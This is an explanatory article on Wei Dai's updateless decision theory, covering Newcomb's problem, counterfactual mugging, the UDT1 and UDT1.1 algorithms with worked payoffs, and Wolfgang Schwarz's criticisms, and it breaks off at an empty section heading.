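# Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

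## Newcomb's problem and the puzzles that led to the theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, published in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An agent that follows UDT works out which plan looks best from the beliefs it started with, then does whatever that plan prescribes for the observation it has received. It does not revise its probabilities when it observes something. UDT gives the same answers as the usual method in everyday decisions, but different ones in a group of thought experiments in which somebody predicts or copies the agent. Dai built the theory to handle those cases.

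### Expected utility, priors and policies

Decision theorists usually assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

Suppose a woman leaving for work is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to her, a walk with the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and getting soaked is worth 0. Before she looks outside, she thinks rain is 40% likely. This is her prior, the probability she assigns before making any observation. Based on this prior alone, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than the 5 from carrying it.

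Then she looks out of the window. She knows that half of all mornings are cloudy, and that it rains after 60% of the cloudy ones and 20% of the clear ones. If she sees clouds, she raises her probability of rain from 40% to 60%, which is called updating. Leaving the umbrella is now worth only 4, so she takes it. On a clear morning, leaving it is worth 8, so she leaves it.

She could also have chosen a policy the night before, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. Under her prior, "carry it if cloudy, leave it if clear" has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. Always leaving it is worth 6, always carrying it 5, and carrying it only under clear skies 4.5. So the best policy contains exactly the acts she would choose after updating. The two match because what she does on clear mornings doesn't affect how cloudy mornings turn out, so she can optimise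 each part of the policy separately. That condition fails in counterfactual mugging, described below.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent performing it, so the act counts as evidence about the world as well as a cause. The two theories usually lead to the same choice. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, is the standard case where they lead to different ones.

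Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe Newcomb's problem as follows in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty. Writers on LessWrong usually call this predictor Omega.

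The causal argument favours taking both boxes. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If q is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Taking both is better whatever q is, so the agent doesn't need to estimate it.

An evidential decision theorist objects to using the same q on both sides. An agent that takes only box B thereby gets strong evidence that box B is full, and an agent that takes both gets strong evidence that it is empty. Write p for the predictor's accuracy, and assume it is the same for either choice:

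- Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000.
- Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000.

With p at 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two amounts are equal when 2p × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. An EDT agent takes one box for any accuracy above that, so the evidential argument only requires a predictor very slightly better than a coin toss.

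CDT agents predictably leave with about $1,000. The usual defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the philosopher James M. Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrational people, and a rational person can't be blamed for missing a prize reserved for the irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes she expects the agent to take, not to how the agent reasons, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. That seems a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument about q.

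Nor is it enough to adopt EDT and move on. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking has no reason to abstain, since abstaining won't remove the lesion. An EDT agent abstains anyway, because smoking would be bad news about its arteries. (Some versions of EDT avoid this result, but they then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

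Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two cases by imagining that someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments. The agent would accept a commitment to take one box, provided the commitment took effect before the prediction, because it would cause the predictor to fill box B. The agent would reject a commitment not to smoke, because it would not improve the agent's health. So a CDT agent can see in advance that being a one-boxer makes more money, but it won't take one box when the time comes unless something forces it to.

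### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The same trouble arises without a predictor in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. The two sit in separate rooms, work through the same considerations, and each choose to cooperate or defect. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

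A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no effect on the copy, and that defecting earns it an extra $1,000 whether the copy cooperates or defects. So it defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000 when each could have had $1 million. An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is very strong evidence that the copy is cooperating too.

David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In the payoffs above, the copy's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, like a full box B, and defecting adds a sure $1,000, like taking box A. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agent should care that its choice and the copy's are bound to match when neither causes the other.

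### Counterfactual mugging

EDT agents do well in both of those puzzles but badly in *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, posted in March 2009. In Nesov (2009), Omega asks for money on tails. Dai later swapped the sides of the coin, and this report uses his convention from here on.

Omega appears, says that it tossed a fair coin that landed heads, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have handed over $100 on heads. Omega is honest and can predict what the agent would do. Nesov also ruled out the more obvious reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn it a reputation. The agent heard nothing about the game until after the toss, so it has made no promises. And the toss was not a quantum event that came out differently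 in half of all parallel worlds, so no substantial share of the agent's counterparts is collecting $10,000 in other branches.

For a CDT agent the matter is simple. Paying causes the loss of $100 and has no other effect, so it refuses.

The EDT agent also refuses. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what is in box B, so taking only that box is good news about its contents. Here, the agent has seen the coin land heads and updated, so it gives heads probability 1, and there is no $10,000 under heads. Its choice may still correlate perfectly with Omega's prediction, but the prediction affects the payoff only on tails. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also gives "No" as the answer under both theories.

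Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A CDT or EDT agent that knew about the game at that point would want to commit itself to paying. Nesov suggested a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega's request. An agent that had signed would pay even after heads, because it would rather lose $100 than $1,000. Unlike the woman with the umbrella, this agent can't optimise the parts of its policy one at a time, because what it would do on heads determines what it receives on tails.

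This conflict is called dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's page on the theory defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. A familiar human example is someone who sets an early alarm in the evening and hits the snooze button in the morning. That person's preferences have changed overnight, whereas the agent facing Omega wants money just as much after the toss as before it, and only its probabilities have changed.

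"Early enough" means something different for the two theories. LessWrong's page treats Omega's prediction as the product of a detailed scan of the agent, which gives the following pattern:

| When the agent may commit itself | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees to pay | Agrees to pay |
| After the scan, before learning how the coin landed | Refuses | Agrees to pay |
| After seeing heads | Refuses | Refuses |

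A CDT agent's promise can influence only a scan that Omega has not yet made. Once the scan exists, promising has no effect on the $10,000 and costs $50 on average. An EDT agent still treats its promise as evidence about the scan, and loses that reason to promise only when it learns that the coin came up heads. But an agent that suspects it might be the simulation running inside Omega may decide to pay under either theory, since its answer might trigger the $10,000.

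Nobody expects to meet Omega, but according to LessWrong these problems matter for artificial intelligence because a dynamically inconsistent AI system has an incentive to modify itself, and such modification is risky. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not replace its own way of deciding when given the chance. CDT and EDT agents who foresee a game like Nesov's are not reflectively consistent.

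### How Dai came to the problem

In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, a retrospective post and discussion, Dai recalled that he first took up decision theory to solve anthropic reasoning. Anthropic reasoning concerns what observers should infer from their own existence and their place among other observers, including copies of themselves.

An early example is a question Dai sent to a mailing list in September 1997. An experimenter puts you to sleep and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes you both in identical rooms; on tails, you wake up alone. What are the probabilities that you are the clone and that the coin landed heads? Dai saw two defensible sets of answers. You might keep heads at 1/2 and split it between original and clone, which gives a 1/4 chance of being the clone. Or you might count the three possible awakenings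 as equally likely, which gives a 1/3 chance of being the clone and a 2/3 chance of heads. Yudkowsky (1997) defended the 1/4 answer in *Re: copying related probability question*, arguing that waking up had supplied no new information about the coin.

By his own account, Dai tried many approaches to such questions and found none satisfactory. He then turned to decision theory as the "source" of probability theory, and realized that a decision theory without updating could avoid the problem. If the agent never has to revise its beliefs on waking, it never has to say how likely it is to be the clone. Dai (2009) had already questioned what such a probability is for in a June post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Suppose an original and a clone share the goal of getting an effective vaccine into at least one of them, and a button gives one vaccine to the original and a different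 vaccine to the clone. Both should press it, and neither needs an opinion about which of them it is to decide this.

Dai's early version of the theory cooperated with its twin in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He took this for a flaw, since conventional wisdom held that defection was rational, and added complications to make it defect. He credits Yudkowsky with the hint that cooperating could be rational after all. He also noticed that his old idea seemed to fit Nesov's puzzle, and began looking for one simple formulation that would cover all the problems then known. This account is Dai's recollection from years later, but the 1997 question and the June 2009 post both support the part about copies.

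In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) wrote that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his timeless decision theory any time soon. Forum members knew that related proposal mostly from hints. Dai therefore offered a synthesis of ideas from the forum "along with a few of my own". The post, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August, did not yet use the word "updateless". Within a week, Yudkowsky (2009) responded with a summary of his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. By then Dai had presented a decision algorithm to the forum, using counterfactual mugging as his first worked example.

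## How Dai's algorithm chooses

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models the decision-maker as an algorithm S that can read its own source code. S receives an input X, a string of bits holding all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, its decision. Dai's first version of the theory, which he later called UDT1, ranks each possible output by what would follow if S returned it on input X.

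### Programs, histories and mathematical intuition

If S returns Y on input X, any program that runs S on X as a step receives Y and continues with it. The choice can also affect programs that never run S. If another programmer has written a function S′ that always gives the same output as S, then S can't return Y unless S′ does too. Dai called these wider effects logical consequences. They are why a predictor's model of the agent matters to the agent's choice, even if the model uses different code.

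Dai treated the physical world as a program too, one that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each program has an execution history, which is a complete record of how it runs. P1's history is E1. The utility function U assigns a number to a whole sequence of histories, E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, one for each program.

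In the simplest case, the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. U is then a weighted sum, w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …, where u1 measures how good a history of P1 is and w1 is the probability that the agent gives to P1. The weights are the agent's prior. The theory is updateless because the programmer fixes U, including the weights, in advance, and no step of the algorithm changes them.

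S usually can't calculate exactly how every program would run if it returned Y. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates what follows from each possible output. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the resulting rule as a formula:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The mathematical intuition, M, gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run exactly as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm multiplies each probability by the utility of the corresponding E and adds up the results to get the expected utility of Y. It does this for every possible output and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

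The algorithm uses two kinds of probability. The weights inside U express uncertainty about which program is the real world, while M expresses uncertainty about what a known program would do. The input X appears only in M, where it determines which runs of S the output will affect. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the opening post of a 2024 series on the theory, describes the role of observations as "locating yourself".

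Dai left two problems open. The first was logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about mathematical facts that the agent lacks the time or ability to work out. Without a theory of it, M is only a name for something that produces sensible probabilities. Dai also described maximizing expected utility under this kind of uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. The second problem was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Someone who wants people to be healthy doesn't have a utility function over execution histories, and Dai had no procedure for producing one. He made the task harder by suggesting that the agent should, by default, have preferences over all mathematical structures, since the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that they all physically exist might be true.

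UDT1's specification is therefore missing two important parts. Dai's examples work because both parts are easy to supply by hand when the world is a few lines of code.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, wrote Newcomb's problem as a three-line program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post from August 2010. Here is an adapted version:

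```
def world():
    box_b = 1000000 if S(X) == "one box" else 0
    extra = 1000 if S(X) == "both boxes" else 0
    return box_b + extra
```

The program runs S twice, first as the predictor's model of the agent and then as the agent's actual choice. Both runs use the same input, so they must give the same output. The program returns $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if S returns "both boxes".

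The causal argument for taking both boxes depends on comparing outcomes with the contents of box B held fixed. That would require the two runs of S to differ, and any competent mathematical intuition assigns probability 0 to such a history. (Slepnev's own agent searches for proofs instead of using a mathematical intuition, but it finds the same two values.) If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the first line runs some other function that usually matches S. M assigns probability 0.99 to a match, and the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's.

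UDT1 and EDT give different answers to the smoking lesion problem. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, an explanatory post from May 2010, argues that a UDT agent would smoke. In Dai's picture, the decision-maker controls the whole source code of S, so a lesion can't have determined any of it beforehand. The correlation between the lesion and the decision therefore disappears, and the agent smokes because smoking is more enjoyable. One reader liked the post but thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The reader has a point, because the original puzzle stipulates that the lesion influences who smokes, and a program without that influence describes a somewhat different situation.

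### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging takes the result of the coin toss as its argument. The agent gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each and starts with $100. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S pays. On tails, it doesn't run S directly. It runs a function called Omega_Predict, which examines S, predicts its output on "heads", and adds $10,000 if that prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

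| Output of S on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT1 agent that has seen heads still makes this calculation with a weight of 1/2 on tails, so it pays. The algorithm doesn't change the weights even though, as critics object, the agent can no longer get the $10,000.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability p whichever output S returns, then:

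- Paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + p × $10,000) = $50 + p × $5,000.
- Refusing is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + (1 − p) × $10,000) = $5,100 − p × $5,000.

The two are equal at p = 0.505, and paying is better above that. So a UDT1 agent will refuse to pay an Omega that predicts barely better than chance. The agent has to judge Omega's accuracy by inspecting Omega_Predict. Dai left out that function's code and assumed that M would find the prediction accurate enough.

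### How the effect of updating returns

Dai's second example shows how an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. The agent's score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, and of one minus that probability if it is white. The score is never positive, and it is very low when the agent is confident and wrong.

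A Bayesian would start with a probability of 5/10 for red. After seeing a red ball, the Bayesian would update to 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red.

UDT1 also reaches 4/9, but by a different calculation. In the program, the balls have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, all with equal weight. Suppose S receives the input "red", meaning the first ball was red. Its output on that input affects only the 1,814,400 orders that begin with a red ball. In 806,400 of these the second ball is also red, and in the other 1,008,000 it is white. If S outputs q, its average score on the second draw over these orders is (4/9) × log q + (5/9) × log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 4/9.

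The orders that begin with a white ball keep their full weight, but they contribute the same amount whatever S returns on "red", so they can't affect which output is best. Dai pointed out that the algorithm can ignore such cases without setting their probabilities to 0 and rescaling the rest. In his sample run the predictions begin 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, as a Bayesian's would, and drop to 0 once all five red balls are gone.

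In counterfactual mugging, the agent can't ignore the tails case, because Omega_Predict depends on what S would return on "heads". UDT1 makes the same choice as updating whenever the cases an observation rules out are logically independent of the agent's response to it.

### Two copies that need to differ

In February 2010, Dai reported a flaw in UDT1. He had often described the algorithm as finding the best overall strategy and then following it, but the 2009 rule only picks the best output for the input it receives. He had assumed that choosing outputs one at a time would still produce the best strategy, because the algorithm accounts for logical correlations between its runs, but he then found an apparent counterexample.

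Omega makes a copy of you and gives the two copies different numbers, 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or option B, without communicating with the other. If they pick different options, each gets $10. If they pick the same option, neither gets anything. There are four policies:

| Policy | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
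| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

This problem is trivial when choosing a whole policy, since either f3 or f4 works. But a UDT1 agent that receives the input "1" has to work out what its output implies about the other copy.

The agent might conclude that if it returns A, the other copy also returns A, and by symmetry that if it returns B, the other copy also returns B. Both options are then worth $0, which can't be right, because $10 is available. Alternatively, it might conclude that returning A means the other copy returns B, and vice versa. Both options are then worth $10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and might as well pick A. But the other copy reasons the same way on the input "2" and also picks A, so they both get nothing.

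McAllister replied in a forum discussion that UDT1 can win this game if it has a suitable M. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the second copy choosing B when it evaluates the first copy's options, and probability 1 to the first copy choosing A when it evaluates the second copy's options. The first copy then expects each copy to get $10 if it chooses A and nothing if it chooses B, so it chooses A. The second copy chooses B for the same kind of reason, so both of M's predictions are correct.

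Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had started from the right answer and built an M to match. With enough freedom to choose M, one can make a UDT1 agent do anything, including the worst possible thing. McAllister then tried to derive a winning M from general conditions. M had to make its forecasts with certainty, its forecast for the output actually chosen had to be true, and its forecast for the alternative had to match what would happen if somebody changed this copy's output but not the other copy's. Every M that met these conditions won the game, but two different Ms met them, one leading to f3 and the other to f4, so the programmer still needed a tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

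McAllister showed that the UDT1 formula doesn't make failure inevitable. But Nesov's objection about the purpose of M seems right. M should be a general method for estimating what follows from an output, and nothing in the description of this game would lead such a method to assign probability 1 to the second copy picking B. McAllister also doubted that the third condition would work for logical counterfactuals in general.

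### UDT1.1 chooses a whole policy

Dai's fix was to make the algorithm do what he had been describing all along. UDT1.1 sets its input aside at first, evaluates every policy it could be following, and picks the best one. Only then does it look up what that policy prescribes for the input. In McAllister's notation, the formula becomes:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm followed f. The input X no longer appears in the formula. The algorithm finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X). It only has to do this calculation once, provided it stores f*.

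In the copying game, both copies find that f3 and f4 tie for first place. They run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way and both choose, for example, f3. The copy with number 1 then returns A and the copy with number 2 returns B. This requires a fixed tie-breaking rule, because if each copy tossed its own coin to choose between f3 and f4, they would fail half the time.

UDT1 can also go wrong when a single policy is best, as an example in the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* shows. Somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to choose $20 in both cases. But suppose a UDT1 agent treats its counterpart's choice as independent of its own and thinks the counterpart will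 choose $20 with probability q. Then the expected value in dollars is 20q for choosing $20 and 10(1 − q) for choosing $10, so the agent takes $10 whenever q is below 1/3. UDT1.1 compares whole policies and always takes $20.

*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains this using game theory. The versions of an agent that receive different inputs are like players who all want the same thing. They can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve by changing only their own. Both versions choosing $10 is one such equilibrium.

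The same distinction applies to functional decision theory (FDT), a related theory Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2017. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that FDT, as originally presented, selects an action for the current observation rather than a whole decision rule. The paper also shows that choosing a rule using prior probabilities does not settle how to work out the rule's consequences. For example, updateless versions of CDT and EDT both take one box, but the CDT version defects in a case where the EDT version cooperates.

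Dai was pessimistic about cooperation between different agents. UDT1.1 works in the copying game because the two copies share source code and preferences, so they arrive at the same policy. Agents with different code and goals can't rely on this. Dai thought that if logical correlation wasn't enough to coordinate an agent with its own copy, it might not be enough to produce a fair outcome between such agents either.

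### Too many policies to search

A practical drawback of UDT1.1 is how quickly the number of policies grows. It equals the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs. The copying game has two outputs and two inputs, so it has 2² = 4 policies. An agent that acts repeatedly has many more, because each policy needs a separate entry for every history of observations the agent might have seen before each action.

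Suppose an agent takes one of two actions at each step and then receives one of two observations. It takes its first action before observing anything, so over three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 histories, and the number of policies has 308 digits. In general, with |A| actions, |O| observations and n steps, there are roughly |A|^(|O|^n) policies.

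*The Story So Far* points out that a cleverer search won't help in general. For any policy, one can construct an environment that gives a good outcome if the agent follows exactly that policy and a terrible one otherwise. An agent that might be in any of these environments can't rule out a policy without checking it. The post attributes the slow progress on UDT to this problem and argues that researchers have to restrict the kinds of environment they consider.

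The UDT1.01 series does this by assuming that the effect of the agent's action in one situation on later observations doesn't depend on what it would do in other situations. The probability of each next observation is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, estimates that describing such an environment takes about |A| × |O|^(2n) numbers, or around 2 million in the ten-step example. The post then proposes tracking only how each action affects expected utility, without recording which situations it helps or harms, which reduces the total to about |A| × |O|^n, or 2,048.

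The agent then goes back to choosing one action at a time, as in UDT1. It starts with an estimate of how it behaves in general, works out which action would raise expected utility if taken slightly more often, and takes that action. The calculation includes ordinary effects on the future, effects on earlier events that depended on a prediction of the action, and effects on branches that didn't happen. The agent also corrects for cases where an earlier self expected the later one to misjudge the value of early commitments.

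In UDT1.01, the agent judges ordinary effects by its current beliefs rather than the original prior. For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which branch would happen. In counterfactual mugging, that is the self just before the toss, which still gives tails a probability of 1/2, so the agent should pay. But the ordinary effects of keeping an earlier commitment can outweigh the commitment if they turn out to be far worse than the earlier self expected.

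An agent that chooses one action at a time may stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. This can still happen in the choice between $10 and $20. If the agent starts out expecting to choose $20 less than a third of the time, each small improvement moves it towards $10. The series accepts this risk on the grounds that an agent with a huge number of possible policies will usually find some small change that helps.

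UDT1.01 also needs beliefs about its own behaviour and its effects, which are part of what Dai left to the mathematical intuition. The plan in the series was to get these beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer. As of the fourth post, UDT1.01 and the inductor still did not work together.

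## Whether to ignore what one has seen

In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent pays $100 for a prize it knows it won't get. Critics find this hard to accept. The disagreement is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The small box contains $1,000, as before. Omega put $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise left it empty. Assume that Omega is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy.

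CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that EDT agents, who take only one box in the standard Newcomb's problem, take both here because they have already seen whether the box that can hold the large prize is full or empty. Either way, taking both gets the agent an extra $1,000.

A UDT1.1 agent compares policies instead. Suppose its policy is to take only the large box when that box is full, and both boxes when it is empty. Omega then fills the large box 99% of the time, so the policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the large one full only when Omega makes a mistake, so that policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The UDT1.1 agent therefore takes the $1,000,000 when it sees the large box full, and leaves the $1,000 it can also see.

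A small change to Omega's rule removes that comfort. Suppose Omega fills the large box only for agents that it predicts would take one box whatever they see. The four policies are then worth:

| Policy | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Always one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $10,010 | $10,010 |

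The best policy is now to take only the large box every time. One time in a hundred, Omega mispredicts this agent's choice and leaves the large box empty. The agent then leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing, even though it knows that the large box is empty and that leaving the money won't fill it.

Under both rules, Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing a particular thing. If Omega instead had to fill the large box exactly when the agent was actually going to take one box, an agent with the policy in the last row would make that impossible. It would take both boxes if the large box was full and only one if it was empty.

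### Observations that can't happen

A different difficulty is that, with a perfect predictor, an agent's policy may have to cover an observation the agent is certain never to make. Under the changed rule, an agent that always takes one box would always find the million, so it would never see an empty box. But whether it gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 depends on what it would do if it saw one.

If an agent that updates saw an empty box, it would have to condition on an event to which it had given probability 0, and the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined for such events.

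Dai's model avoids the undefined formula because it treats an observation as an input string. S returns some output on "empty" whether or not the agent ever sees an empty box, and Omega can find that output by running S on a fake observation. An agent that receives "empty" might therefore be the run inside Omega's prediction, or it might have been wrong about Omega. It doesn't have to decide which, because if its prior gives some weight to worlds where Omega makes mistakes, those worlds already count in the expected utility of each policy.

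### The argument for following the policy

The case for leaving the $1,000 has four premises:

1. Before Omega makes its prediction, this policy has a higher expected utility than any other.
2. An agent that could bind itself to the policy at that point should do so.
3. The agent wants the same things afterwards, and the policy already allowed for everything it might see.
4. An agent should do of its own accord what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance.

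The first premise follows by arithmetic once the agent has a prior and knows how Omega's prediction depends on its policy. Both sides accept the second. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the conclusion and calls some of its consequences insane, but he considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. By committing, he means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. On that reading, one can accept the second premise without taking a view on what an agent should do if it still has a decision to make.

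Critics can object to the third premise on the grounds that the agent has learned something important, which is which of the possible cases is real. Even if the policy allowed for that case, it included a loss there for the sake of gains in other cases, and the agent now knows that it won't receive those gains.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Its supporters often appeal to a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert with no cash. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $10,000 once she gets there. In the desert, she would gladly strap on a bomb set to blow off her arm if she didn't pay. If she would do that to make herself pay, it seems odd to say that she shouldn't pay without the bomb. Opponents reply that the bomb would give her a reason to pay when she reached the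 city, and that without it she has none.

Philosophers debated this premise long before Dai. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, and he applied similar ideas to Newcomb's problem in 1989. Christopher Meacham came closer to UDT in 2010 by proposing that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act. Dai's version differs mainly in treating the agent as an algorithm whose output other programs may match.

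### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory. He criticizes that theory, but most of his criticism applies equally to UDT. He thinks an agent can sometimes benefit from being the kind that acts irrationally, but that this doesn't make the act rational.

In Schwarz's main example, someone threatens to ruin you by revealing an indiscretion unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never face such a threat again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You have already been threatened and can no longer choose to avoid that, even though blackmailers may tend to leave people alone if they would refuse.

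A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the best advance policy may also be to pay, depending on how often the blackmailer is wrong. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure would cost you $100,000, and he threatens 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1 = $0.99 on average, and refusing costs 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000, so a UDT agent would pay. With these error rates, it would refuse only if the demand were above about $1,010. It would refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatened fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz answered that such a blackmailer is possible, which is enough for his argument. Still, the example has to be this extreme before the theory gives the answer he finds insane.

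Another commenter suggested a more everyday case, which Schwarz reworked. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She persuades him that she would have paid him only $10 if she had predicted that he would keep the $9. An agent with a policy of returning the $9 ends up with $11, and one with a policy of keeping it ends up with $10. So Fred should return the $9 because that policy leaves him $1 better off, even though he can see the $20 in his wallet.

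Supporters of the advance policy often point out that agents who follow it end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. If two agents each face a full box, the one that takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000 and the one that takes only the full box leaves with $1,000,000. The policy-follower ends up richer on average only because it finds full boxes more often. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should take this into account when designing an agent to do well over its whole lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits that he can't prove this from neutral premises.

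Some commenters argued that Schwarz's examples are impossible, because a perfect blackmailer would never threaten someone who refuses. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors. Someone else argued that the person facing the threat might be hypothetical, existing only in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. I think he is right that the first objection fails if the predictor is fallible. The second needs a further argument for giving hypothetical selves any weight.

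Schwarz also describes a case where he thinks functional decision theory (FDT) makes an agent's whole life worse. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you might never have existed, so you follow it, have children and are miserable. One commenter objected that the comparison with CDT is unfair, because the CDT agent can have a good life by staying childless, whereas the FDT agent's alternative is probably no life at all.

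Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about instead. A proud CDT agent that would rather expose a blackmailer than give in is a poor target for blackmail, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz points out that this situation practically never arises. A commenter objected that the proposal confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for achieving them. The distinction matters if the goals are fixed and the designer can choose only the decision procedure.

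### Getting the same policy by updating differently

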